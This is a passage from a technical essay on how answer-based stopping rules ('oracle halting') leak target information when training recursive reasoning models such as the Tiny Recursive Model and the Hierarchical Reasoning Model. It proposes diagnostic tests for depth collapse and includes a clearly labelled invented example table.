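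If the training rule checks each cell separately and stops updating it as soon as it is correct, the pattern of stopped and running cells carries 23 bits on average in the same example, about 3,000 times as much as the decision to continue updating the whole grid. The model can use this information in every cell, because a digit that has stopped changing is certainly correct and rules out the same digit elsewhere in its row, column and box.

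Language models that decide when to stop separately for each token have the same problem. Whether a token gets a second pass depends on the next token, which is what the model has to predict. In Fu and colleagues' model, first-pass predictions are correct 78.7% of the time on average. For a prediction with that chance of being correct, a second pass provides 2.2 bits of information about the next token.

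These small amounts add up over a long text. Fu and colleagues tested a model with 0.6 billion weights that had trained with two passes on every token. It solved 38 of 100 mathematics problems when it always ran both passes. It solved 77 when they used the predictions of a model with 32 billion weights as stand-ins for the correct tokens and stopped after the first pass wherever its prediction matched the larger model's. Fu and colleagues see this gain as potential that better stopping could unlock. But some of it must come from the larger model's knowledge, because its predictions helped choose between two candidates at each of thousands of tokens.

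Other control signals inside a network can leak information about the answer in the same way. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a method called Expert Choice, each expert picks tokens from the whole sequence, so a token's assignment depends partly on words that come after it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate that the assignments in a model with nine such layers, 16 experts and two experts per token could carry about 50 bits per token. This is an upper limit, not a measurement of how much leaks, but 15 bits are enough to identify the next token in their vocabulary of about 32,000. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) reaches the same figure by counting every assignment the method allows. Wang, Gao and colleagues'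 own method balances the load using only earlier batches, so the balancing does not leak information about later tokens.

A single stopping time can carry much less information. With at most 16 steps, it has 16 possible values, so it carries at most 4 bits per example on average. That is little information about a whole grid, but it could be enough to determine the answer to a multiple-choice question.

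### Why a halting head adds no new information

A halting head also trains on the correct answer, but when it stops an example it reveals nothing new about that example. Its score is a function of the state, $q_t = h(z_t)$, and the state is a function of the input and the weights. Anyone with the input and the weights could compute the decision in advance, so

$$P(y \mid x,\ \text{still running}) = P(y \mid x)$$

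With oracle halting this equality fails, because two examples with identical inputs and different answers stop at different times.

In the two-answer example, the head receives the same state 1,000 times, labeled "correct" 800 times and "wrong" 200 times, so its best output is 0.8 for all of them. Neither a stopping threshold of 0.5 nor one of 0.9 then produces a second step that reverses the first. At 0.5, every example stops. At 0.9, every example continues, so the second step trains on all 1,000 and learns to answer A again.

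The head still sends inputs that look hard on to later steps, and those steps specialise in them. This specialisation stays appropriate at inference because the head selects inputs the same way as in training.

The labels shaped the head's weights, and this matters when the model memorises. A head that has memorised which training puzzles the first step gets wrong will stop and continue almost exactly as the oracle would, so on those puzzles the later steps again receive only failures. The equality above still holds, since the head computes everything from the input and the weights, but the weights now contain the answers to the training puzzles and not to new ones. A halting head therefore removes the direct leak but leaves an indirect one that grows with overfitting.

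Training with a learned head instead of the oracle doesn't necessarily give a better model either. When Fu and colleagues trained the two-pass network on a learned head's decisions, it averaged 28.7% on the mathematics problems, compared with 35.9% with the frozen reference model. They attribute this to the same kind of circular dependency that made training collapse in their other comparison.

Fu and colleagues train their better model with stopping decisions based on the answer, but a head makes those decisions when the model runs, so the second pass is only safe if the head is cautious. When they forced every token through a second pass, it spoiled 53% of the correct predictions and repaired 50% of the wrong ones. By this rough estimate, a second pass helps only when the first prediction has more than about a 52% chance of being wrong. They set a high threshold for continuing, and only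 about 7% of tokens get a second pass.

### Target leakage and the imitation gap

Data miners have long known the general problem as target leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as bringing in information about the target that a model should not legitimately have, and recommends separating the data used for learning from the data used for prediction. Oracle halting leaks information about the answer through the control flow of the training program. An ordinary inspection for leakage could miss this, because no column of the data contains the answer and the test puzzles may be completely separate from the training puzzles.

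Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reviews from 17 fields that together identified errors in 329 papers, with leakage a problem in every field. They explain that leakage inflates performance estimates because the leaked relationships are absent from the setting the scientific claims are about. Oracle halting inflates accuracy in training, and in evaluation too if the evaluator keeps the rule. If the evaluator drops it, the score accurately reflects a model that the rule has made worse.

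A related problem occurs when a learner imitates an expert who can see more than it can. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference in behaviour the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between several doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which the agent can find only by trial and error. The others are unlocked. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A learner that can't see this learns to open an unlocked door at random. With four doors in total, its average reward is −2/3, when it could have learned the code and received 1.

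Weihs and colleagues prove that such a learner learns the average of the expert's choices over all the situations it cannot distinguish. A halting head that imitates the oracle does the same. The oracle stops 800 of the 1,000 identical examples and continues 200, so the head learns 0.8. Averaging does less harm here than with the doors, because the average is an accurate estimate of the chance of being correct, and applying a threshold to it can produce a sensible decision.

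Under oracle halting, the hidden information does not average out for the later steps. During training, the model keeps running only if its last answer was wrong, and the later steps learn to rely on this. In use, the model can reach those steps even when its last answer was correct.

### When the signal is legitimate

The signal is legitimate if the same check will be available when the model is used. A short program can test whether a completed Sudoku grid keeps the given digits and obeys the rules, without knowing the solution. If that program controls stopping in training and in use, the model takes a second step only when its first grid was wrong, so it should move away from that grid. In the two-answer example, a model with such a check would be correct 100% of the time in use as well. Huang, Chen and colleagues make a similar exception for code, where unit tests can judge a program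 without a stored answer.

The check doesn't have to be perfect when the model is in use. If it accepts a wrong answer, the model returns the same answer it would have given after one step. Rejecting a correct answer does more harm, because the example then goes to a step that has learned to discard that answer. Suppose the check in the two-answer example rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The model keeps 720 of its 800 correct answers and fixes 180 of the 200 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 90%. With these proportions, the second step raises accuracy as long as the check is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one.

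## Is a one-step answer a shortcut, and how to test for it

Oracle halting can leave a model with later steps that are useless or harmful. This matters less if one step solves every problem the model will face, because stopping there is then efficient. But if one step solves only the sort of problem that appeared in training, the model may have learned a shortcut.

### Shortcuts, overfitting and efficient solutions

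*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on new data from the training distribution but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. The training stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learns the positions instead of the shapes. It does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the positions change.

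They treat a rule that fails even on new data from the training distribution as overfitting. By this definition, a network that recognises its training Sudokus and fills in the memorised solutions in one step has overfitted. A one-step rule is a shortcut only if it solves unseen Sudokus of the same difficulty but fails on ones that need more steps. The box-tracking network described earlier is a clear example of a shortcut, because it kept its one-pass solution and failed on lists much longer than those it trained on.

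Overfitting can also look like a collapse. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports a "late collapse" of the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku-Extreme. Test accuracy fell from 88.3% at the best checkpoint to 77.3% at the end of training, while training accuracy kept rising. This drop doesn't show that the model's later steps had stopped contributing.

Needing only a few steps on easy data is not a flaw. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that the Tiny Recursive Model solves most easy Sudokus, and most mazes on a 30×30 grid, within the first few steps. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so a tester has to decide which problems the model should solve before calling the model's rule a shortcut.

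The leak through the stopping decision doesn't fit these categories well. A model can solve nearly every new puzzle while the answer key controls stopping, then fail on the same puzzles when the key is removed. Because the puzzles come from the training distribution, this failure would count as overfitting, but training on more puzzles would not fix it.

### When the training input reveals the answer

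The closest known case comes from language models, which usually train by teacher forcing. The model learns to predict each token of a correct text from the correct tokens before it, but in use it has only its own earlier output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) tests this on a graph with several paths leading out from a central node. The input lists all the links in random order, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. An easy method is to start at the goal and follow the links back to the centre.

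The models did not learn this method. During training, teacher forcing gives a model the correct previous node, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up which link leaves that previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. Only the first node after the centre requires working out which path leads to the goal. Once the model has fitted all the other nodes with the cheat, it has only that first node from which to learn the whole method.

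Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on up to 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, the models chose the right path about $1/d$ of the time, which is chance. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result.

To confirm the mechanism, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct first node with a random one. The models followed the path from that node to its end nearly 100% of the time, except on graphs with many paths, where training was difficult. Hiding the correct tokens during training let some models learn the task on the easier graphs. Writing the path backwards from the goal, which removes the need to look ahead, also worked.

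Oracle halting resembles this case because training supplies information about the answer that is unavailable when the model is used. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the cheat would persist even with unlimited training data. The reversal in the earlier example with answers A and B would also persist.

Teacher forcing reveals part of the answer through the input, whereas oracle halting reveals only that the run has not ended. With five paths, the correct first node identifies the right path and provides 2.32 bits, while learning that a random guess was wrong provides 0.32 bits and leaves four candidates. With only two paths, either signal provides one bit. Teacher forcing leaves the first token with too little to learn from, while oracle halting harms the later steps.

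Later work suggests that the leak was not the whole explanation. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that models fail the original task even on graphs with nine nodes, then made it learnable with ordinary teacher forcing through small changes. One change was to list each path's links in order, though still mixed with those of other paths. The cheat was still available, so blocking it is not essential. Another change was to mask or replace some earlier tokens in training, which worked on small graphs but less well on larger ones. Frydenlund argues that the model needs training targets that cover parts of the required procedure, and that masking helps because it creates them.

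The same caution applies to oracle halting. A change that removes the leak may improve a model for another reason, such as giving its later steps more varied training. An experiment therefore has to vary the leak and these other factors separately.

### More steps on harder problems

In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) tested whether spending more steps on harder problems shows that a model has learned a general procedure. Their system, ANIRA, is a looped language model that chooses how many rounds to run for each token. One version chooses before the loop starts, and the other decides after each round whether to stop. Both learn from the prediction loss and a penalty on depth, not from a rule that stops at a correct answer.

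Moosa and colleagues tested ANIRA on tasks whose difficulty they could set, including arithmetic with 3 to 16 operations and tracing dependencies in graphs with 3 to 30 nodes. ANIRA reached 94.3% accuracy on the arithmetic and 100% on the graphs, and used more rounds as the problems grew. It also used more rounds on larger inputs in CLRS-Text, a collection of standard algorithmic problems such as sorting and string matching.

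On CLRS-Text, however, accuracy fell sharply at input sizes missing from training, even those between sizes the model had trained on. A shortage of rounds probably does not explain the drop at those intermediate sizes, because the model handled larger inputs under the same limit of six. Moosa and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate solutions for particular sizes. In arithmetic, accuracy also fell sharply beyond 16 operations, though more slowly in the version that decides after each round.

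A model can use more rounds on harder problems without having learned a general method, because input size is visible to it and often indicates how much work a problem needs. On the graph task, after accounting for graph size, the version that chooses the number of rounds in advance based its choice mostly on the number of links leaving a node. The other version's choices followed the progress of the search more closely. Both versions failed at the unseen CLRS-Text sizes.

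A high step count can mislead too, because a model may use many steps without using more on harder problems. On three sets of school mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, the version that chooses its number of steps in advance used an average of 6.06, 6.00 and 5.98 of the eight available steps, while its accuracy fell from 45.7% to 24.1% and then 5.8%. A test for collapse has to measure accuracy at each step as well as the number of steps.

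### Forced-exit curves by difficulty

The first test is to group held-out problems by difficulty, run the model for the full number of steps on every problem, and measure each group's accuracy at each step. In a collapsed model, accuracy is flat from the first step in every group and lower for harder problems. If accuracy is flat but high in every group, one step is enough. If accuracy falls after the first step, this suggests a leak or too little training in keeping correct answers.

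Glass and colleagues give an example of a healthy curve. They trained a simplified version of the Tiny Recursive Model with at most 16 steps and a halting head, then switched the head off and ran every test Sudoku for a fixed number of steps. Accuracy was 85.1% with 8 steps, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64.

A nearly flat accuracy curve is harder to interpret. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a released Tiny Recursive Model on 400 visual pattern puzzles. It solved 38.25% after one round of recursion and 40.50% after four, with no further gain at six. They conclude that this model's recursion is effectively shallow. But the rounds they counted were latent cycles, which are normally subdivisions of a step, and they did not separate the puzzles by difficulty. The curve could be flat because the puzzles rarely need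 more rounds or because the model cannot use them.

Human difficulty ratings may not be good enough for grouping problems by difficulty. Among 1,000 hard Sudokus, Krishna and colleagues found that those still unsolved after 512 steps had slightly lower difficulty ratings than the others. Tasks with an adjustable number of operations, like the arithmetic used to test ANIRA, give a more reliable scale.

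A flat curve also doesn't show that oracle halting caused it. Ouro was trained without oracle halting, yet *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* cites a finding that Ouro's answer is fixed several iterations before its gate fires. But not all looped language models settle early. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) found that in a 24-step model trained without adaptive halting, only about half of token predictions had settled by step 16, and 19.1% settled only at the last step. These figures track changes in predictions, which may not be improvements.

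A rising curve rules out complete collapse, but it does not show that the model improves its answers gradually. Ren and Liu found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's average loss falls smoothly from step to step, but the error on a single puzzle typically stays level for many steps and then drops suddenly to zero. They also found that later steps reduced the average loss faster as training progressed. If a model is collapsing, the curve should flatten during training, so it is worth measuring at several checkpoints.

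### Step counts in training and in use

The second test compares the number of training losses at each step with the number of steps that held-out problems need. If almost all losses fall on step 1 while many held-out problems remain unsolved at that step, that is a warning sign. The full distribution of losses across steps is more useful than the mean, because a few unsolved problems can account for much of the training at later steps.

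A falling step count is not enough to show collapse. ANIRA's number of rounds rose early in training, often close to the maximum, then fell while accuracy held up. It is also not a problem if a model needs more steps in use than it ran in training, as long as the extra steps help. Krishna and colleagues' main model had a normal limit of 16 steps. When allowed to continue to 512, it solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16, typically at around step 62.

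### Any-step accuracy and lost answers

Any-step accuracy minus final-step accuracy is the share of problems that the model solved at some step but got wrong at the end. If the later steps have had too little training to be useful, any-step accuracy barely exceeds first-step accuracy. A leak can push any-step accuracy far above both first-step and final-step accuracy, because the model tries a new candidate at each step. Chance guesses also raise it, so the comparison should include the score expected from guessing.

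In Krishna and colleagues' main model, any-step accuracy rose from 59.2% within 16 steps to 87.5% within 512. Of the 875 puzzles it solved, 859 stayed solved at every later step. The other 16 went wrong again for a time but were correct at step 512, so final-step accuracy equaled any-step accuracy. A model that only worked through a list of guesses would not keep its correct answers like this.

The fourth test measures these losses directly. It keeps running the model on every problem after the first correct answer and counts how often a later step changes that answer. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan's random first node, this puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training. The test needs easy problems as well as hard ones, because the Hierarchical Reasoning Model kept its answers on hard Sudokus but not on very easy ones. It should also accept any valid answer, because otherwise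 a switch between two equally good maze routes could count as a loss.

Lost answers alone do not prove a leak, because the model may never have practised keeping a correct answer. The formula for the best second prediction suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. A step that has learned from the leak moves to the candidate that the first step ranked second, while a step that only lacks practice would not be expected to favour that candidate. This check works best on problems with few possible answers, since ranking whole Sudoku grids is difficult.

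### Controls with random depth

The first four tests describe a trained model but can't show that oracle halting caused its behaviour, because a network may be unable to solve hard problems at any depth, however it is trained. The fifth test is to train new models with the same architecture, data and number of weight updates, but to draw each example's number of steps at random, without checking whether the answer is correct.

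Two versions of this control separate the explanations. The first shuffles the stopping times from the oracle-halting run among the examples. Each step keeps its share of the training, but continuing no longer reveals that the answer is wrong. If this restores the later steps, they had enough training, and the problem was either the leak or a lack of practice at keeping correct answers, which the shuffle also provides. The second version spreads the stopping times evenly up to the limit. If only this version helps, the later steps had too little training.

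With a limit of 16 steps, a control that spreads its stopping points evenly averages 8.5 steps per example. If the oracle-halting run averaged 1.1, the control would see only about one-eighth as many examples in the same number of updates. If the control still performs better, that is strong evidence that the later steps needed training, but if it does worse, the reason could be that it saw fewer examples.

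The closest published comparison seems to be an ablation by Huang and colleagues, who varied the halting mechanism of their puzzle models and found that its effect depends on whether the model has one internal state or two. The result of a control run on one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. Two models train under oracle halting with a limit of two steps, and each then runs both steps on 1,000 held-out problems. The first model has memorised most of its training problems, so its second step gets almost no training. The second model often answers wrongly at the first step, so its second step gets plenty of training, but only on problems the first step got wrong.

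| Invented measurement | Starved second step | Leaking stop signal |
|---|---|---|
| First-step accuracy in training | 99% | 60% |
| Share of training losses on step 2 | 1% | 29% |
| Held-out accuracy at step 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Held-out accuracy at step 2 | 60% | 26% |
| Any-step accuracy | 61% | 80% |
| Correct first answers lost at step 2 | 10 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Wrong first answers corrected at step 2 | 10 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
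| Step 2 accuracy after training with shuffled stopping times | 61% | 66% |
| Step 2 accuracy after training with one or two steps, equally likely | 75% | 67% |

Both models are equally accurate after one step, and neither does better with more steps. An evaluator who used the answer key to decide when to stop would report 61% for the starved model and 80% for the leaking one, even though the leaking model's second step is much more destructive.

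Shuffling the stopping times helps the leaking model because its second step also trains on problems that the first step got right. Spreading the steps evenly adds little more, since it raises the second step's share of the losses only from 29% to 33%. Shuffling changes almost nothing for the starved model, but the even spread raises its second step's share from 1% to 33% and its accuracy to 75%. This happens even though the model trains on about a third fewer problems in the same number of updates.

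## What happens in models whose training depth depends on correctness

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model approximate oracle halting. Each uses the correct answer to train a halting head, whose score then determines when training on a puzzle stops. A well-trained head stops at nearly the same step as oracle halting would, so these models should have collapsed if stopping at correct answers always caused depth collapse. They have not, and the details of their halting rules suggest why.

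### Two scores in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

At the end of each step, the halting head of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model computes two scores between 0 and 1 from the state, one for halting and one for continuing. Wang and colleagues train both with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Halting brings a reward of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Continuing brings nothing by itself, but the model can still collect the reward by halting later. The targets for the two scores are

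$$g^{\text{halt}}_t = \mathbf{1}[a_t = y], \qquad g^{\text{cont}}_t = \max\left(q^{\text{halt}}_{t+1},\ q^{\text{cont}}_{t+1}\right)$$

The halting target comes from the answer key, while the continue target is bootstrapped from the model's own estimates at the next step. At the step limit, the continue target is $q^{\text{halt}}_{t+1}$ alone. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) defines the total loss at each step as the loss on the answer plus the head's cross-entropy error on these two targets.

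During training, a run stops when the head's halting score is higher than its continue score. The correctness label trains the head but does not itself stop the run. Suppose the first grid is wrong and the head gives 0.3 for halting and 0.5 for continuing, so the program continues. At the second step the head gives 0.7 for halting and 0.6 for continuing, so the program stops, even if the second grid is also wrong. The first step's targets are 0 for halting, because the grid was wrong, and 0.7 for continuing. If the second grid is wrong too, its halting target is also 0, which trains the head to give similar states lower halting scores in future runs. Likewise, a correct grid gets another step if its halting score is below its continue score.

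These rewards do not favour short runs. If a correct grid stays correct, the model earns a reward of 1 whether it halts or continues. Both scores should therefore approach 1, and small estimation errors determine which is higher. Even so, the model averaged fewer than two steps per puzzle in training on Sudoku-Extreme.

Wang and colleagues also force some runs to continue. With probability $\varepsilon$, the program draws a minimum number of steps uniformly from 2 to the limit. Otherwise the minimum is 1. The head cannot stop a run before this minimum.

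### One score in the Tiny Recursive Model

Computing the continue target requires running the model one step ahead, so each weight update needs two forward passes, as Jolicoeur-Martineau points out. The Tiny Recursive Model drops the continue score and trains only the halting score, with the exact-match loss given earlier. The score is a logit, and training on a puzzle stops when it is above zero, meaning an estimated probability of more than one half. At test time, both models run all 16 steps, whatever their heads output.

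Restoring the two-score version lowered accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.4% to 86.1%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider a significant difference. Both versions stop early during training, but they train the head differently. The results table lists the 86.1% version as "w/ ACT" (Adaptive Computation Time), which could wrongly suggest that the 87.4% model trained without early stopping.

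The experiment mentioned earlier, in which the model generalised worse without early stopping, may be closer to oracle halting. But Jolicoeur-Martineau describes it only as "removing ACT with the option of stopping when the solution is reached", which could mean replacing the head with oracle halting or removing both the head and early stopping. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation is that the model spent too much time on the same puzzles. This fits the second reading better, since with oracle halting the model would also have moved on from solved puzzles. The experiment can't count as a test of oracle halting without an accuracy figure or a fuller description.

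### How closely a trained head follows the answer key

Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, trained a slightly modified Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku-Extreme and recorded how its halting changed during training:

| Weight updates | Correct cells | Solved puzzles | Mean halting step | Correlation of the head's signal with actual convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64.2% | 10.2% | 15.0 | 0.76 |
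| 1,500 | 69.2% | 19.3% | 13.9 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 75.1% | 30.8% | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| 4,500 | 89.9% | 73.5% | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| 6,500 | 94.3% | 84.7% | 4.4 | 1.00 |

The head's signal became accurate early, but runs got much shorter only once the model could solve most puzzles. Dillon concludes that the model learns what to predict before it learns when to stop.

Other measurements confirm that a trained head is accurate. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (Kolawole, Jim and colleagues, 2026) examines looped models after compression, which stores their weights with fewer bits. In 43 compressed versions of released Sudoku models, each of which kept at least half of its original accuracy, the answer was wrong in at most 0.7% of cases when the head signalled a stop. Stopping there kept at least 99% of the correct answers. On such models, halting by the head and halting by the answer key would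 produce nearly the same runs.

Dillon's log also fits the first part of the feedback loop described earlier, in which better answers shorten the runs. If the training runs were as long as those in the log, the first step's share of the losses rose from about 7% to about 20%. But the log's final accuracy is close to the model's 85.5% on test puzzles, which suggests that Dillon measured both on puzzles outside the training set, so the training runs may have been shorter than those in the log.

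Accuracy kept rising as the runs got shorter, and the loop did not end in collapse. The mean halting step was still 4.4 at the last checkpoint because failed puzzles kept the average up. Dillon reports that the head's estimate stays below one half on failed puzzles, so they run to the step limit. The 15% of puzzles that the model still failed would account for more than half of the average.

Early stops were also usually correct, which helps in judging whether a one-step answer is a shortcut. Dillon ran three trained models on four rotations of each puzzle and took the answer from whichever of the 12 runs stopped first. This solved 97.2% of puzzles using 18.5 steps in total, compared with 91.5% and 192 steps when Dillon averaged the predictions of all the runs. On 86.3% of puzzles, at least one run stopped at the first step, and 99.2% of those answers were correct. Accuracy was 78% on puzzles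 that needed eight or more steps. These figures describe the fastest of 12 runs, so a typical single run takes longer, but they show that many one-step answers are efficient solutions to new puzzles of the same kind.

Dillon's paper also describes "oracle-first training", in which the program keeps four versions of part of the state, runs them side by side, and trains only on the one whose answer has the lowest loss. This differs from oracle halting because the correct answer determines which attempt the model learns from but does not directly determine when it stops. A model trained this way solved 96.9% of puzzles with a single attempt at test time, compared with 85.5% for the baseline.

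This method does leak a little information about the answer. Before the next step, the program copies part of the winning state to the other three attempts. A choice among four can carry up to two bits, and the model doesn't get this help at test time. The high accuracy shows that a leak from the answer key doesn't always ruin a model. This leak gives the next step a better starting point, whereas continuing under oracle halting reveals that the model's last answer was wrong.

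### Why short runs need not starve the later steps

The random minimum probably explains part of why the recursive models avoid collapse. Glass and colleagues describe it as part of the Tiny Recursive Model's training and apply it to 10% of runs. Jolicoeur-Martineau's pseudocode leaves it out, so anyone who rebuilt the model from that would train it under a stricter rule.

Suppose that a model solves every training puzzle at the first step and its head always stops as soon as it can. Without a random minimum, every loss falls on step 1. With a limit of 16 steps and a random minimum on 10% of runs, the extended runs average nine steps, so the overall mean is

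$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$$

About 56% of the losses then fall on step 1 and 29% fall after step 4. That is more late training than a model that solves 30% of the puzzles still running at each step would get from oracle halting alone. If the Hierarchical Reasoning Model used the same settings, its average of fewer than two steps was close to the minimum the rule allows, but a good part of its training still fell on later steps.

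Many of the extended runs continue from a solved grid, so they also train the model to leave a correct answer unchanged. Oracle halting doesn't train this because it stops the model once its answer is correct.

A random minimum is less effective against the leak when stopping depends on the answer key. In the earlier example of 800 A cases and 200 B cases, a random minimum on 10% of runs sends 80 A cases and all 200 B cases to the second step. The second step still learns to answer B, with 71% confidence instead of 100%. The minimum would have to apply to more than a quarter of runs before A became the better second answer. At 10%, the reversal disappears only when the first answer is more than ten times as likely as the runner-up.

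The two recursive models don't have this direct leak, because their heads compute the decision to stop from the state. The random minimum mainly gives them training at later steps. An experiment that removed only the random minimum would show how much they depend on it.

### Short training runs and long test runs

The forced-exit curve shows whether the later steps are still useful. Kolawole and colleagues measured this curve for a released Tiny Recursive Model on 1,000 Sudokus. The model solved 28.4% of them after one step and 74.2% after 32. Most of its correct answers depend on later steps, so the network inside the loop has not collapsed.

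The Hierarchical Reasoning Model also gains from steps it seldom took in training. Kolawole and colleagues found that the model's halting rule could shorten test runs on Sudoku by a factor of 1.5 with no loss of accuracy. The model therefore still used about 11 of the 16 steps on new puzzles, compared with fewer than two in training, probably because of how well it fits its training puzzles. The average run length in training is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the model will need on new puzzles.

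Jolicoeur-Martineau cites similar evidence from an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual pattern puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model reached 39% accuracy when trained with deep supervision and 19% when trained with a single supervised step. This suggests that training over several steps improved accuracy, but because it compares two ways of training, it doesn't show how much each step of one trained model contributes.

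Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learns a halting policy in training but ignores it in evaluation. They turned the policy on for Sudoku and tried two rules. One stopped the model when the halting score passed a threshold, and the other stopped it when the difference between the halting and continue scores did. Although the halting head is so accurate, neither rule improved the model's accuracy at any threshold they tried, and running the maximum number of steps gave the best results.

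Ge and colleagues ask whether a model that does best with the same number of steps on every puzzle is really recurrent or works like a very deep ordinary network. This distinction doesn't matter for depth collapse. Either way, if the maximum number of steps works best, the later steps correct more answers than they spoil.

Kolawole and colleagues found instead that stopping by the head raised accuracy by an average of 1.23 percentage points over running all 16 steps, while using 8.15 steps on average. They tested 46 versions of recursive puzzle models, including original, compressed and deliberately noisy ones. For each model, they chose a stopping rule on one set of puzzles, using the original weights, and tested it on another set.

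Most of that gain came from damaged models. Some of these reach the correct answer and then lose it, so stopping early preserves it. In one test, noise in the weights had cut a Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy to 29.8%, and using the head to decide when to stop raised it to 52.9%. For Tiny Recursive Models that still worked well on Sudoku, the head roughly halved the number of steps and lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that halting doesn't make a working model more accurate.

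The saving depends on giving different puzzles different numbers of steps. When Kolawole and colleagues gave every puzzle the head's average number instead, the Tiny Recursive Models lost 4 to 5 points and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model lost 2.4, so the later steps do affect the results.

### Stopping training with a solved check

Zhang and Swoboda (2026) go further in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* and let the stored answer stop training directly. They adapted the Tiny Recursive Model to two standard problems. In the travelling salesman problem, the model must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the maximum independent set problem, it must choose as many nodes of a graph as possible, with no two sharing a link. Conventional solvers supply the training answers.

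After each step, a solved check compares the model's current answer with the stored one. For round trips, the predicted next city has to match the stored route at every city. For independent sets, the program adds nodes in order of their scores, skips any that conflict with earlier choices, and passes the result if it is at least as large as the stored set. A run ends when the check passes or when it reaches the step limit, which is 16 for round trips and usually 32 for independent sets. The model still has a halting head, but the head's loss does not affect the weights and its score does not affect stopping.

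This is oracle halting with two changes. First, the check for independent sets accepts any set that is large enough, so the stopping rule does not penalise an equally good alternative, although the loss still compares each node with the one stored set. Second, Zhang and Swoboda impose a random minimum number of steps on a small fraction of runs, explicitly so that later steps keep receiving a gradient.

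Early halting in the original Tiny Recursive Model has been described as a form of hard mining, because easy examples stop early and the remaining steps go to hard ones. But concentrating on failures doesn't always help. When Dillon tripled the loss on puzzles whose halting estimate was below one half, the model did worse than with standard training. Early in training, 91% of puzzles fell into this group, so the extra weight overwhelmed the rest of the training signal.

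Zhang and Swoboda report strong results and no sign of training failure. On round trips through 500 cities, the model's routes were on average 0.11% longer than the best possible, the smallest gap among the learned solvers they compared. On random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes, the model's independent sets were 1.11% smaller than a conventional solver's when the model made 10 parallel attempts, and 0.38% larger when it made 200.

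These results don't rule out depth collapse, because much of the solving happens outside the loop and could help even a network that did all its useful computation in one step. For independent sets on the random graphs, the program runs the model, commits to at most two nodes, removes them and their neighbours, and repeats on what is left. In one comparison, this procedure alone cut the gap from 9.06% to 2.67%. For round trips, a separate local search repairs the final route.

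The published depth comparison doesn't settle the question either. When the program committed to eight nodes at a time on the random graphs, 16 and 32 steps gave almost identical results. When it committed to two at a time, 32 steps gave a small but consistent gain. Zhang and Swoboda don't report accuracy when the model runs for only one step, so the similar results at 16 and 32 steps could mean that it needs 16 steps or that it needs only one. They also don't report how long the training runs were.

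The checks may have been too hard to pass for the models to collapse to a single step. On new random graphs, a single readout without restarts gave sets about 10% smaller than the stored ones, a shortfall of four or five nodes. Unless the model did much better on its training graphs, most runs would have reached the limit. The check for round trips is even stricter. If the model predicted the next city correctly 99% of the time, independently for each of 500 cities, the whole route would match only 0.7% of the time.

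A second benchmark, with graphs derived from logic problems, would be a better place to look for collapse. The model made 10 attempts without restarts and solved almost every graph exactly, so the training check probably passed much more often. A forced-exit curve on these graphs would show whether the later steps remained useful.

For round trips, Zhang and Swoboda's test-time procedure also protects the model from the leak. They decode a route after every step and keep the shortest, so a worse route from a later step can't replace a good one. This needs no stored solution. A model that had learned to try a different answer after each failure might even benefit, because the program would keep the best one. For independent sets on the random graphs, the program commits to nodes only after the last step of each round and compares only the finished sets from the parallel attempts, so a harmful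 late step could lower the score.

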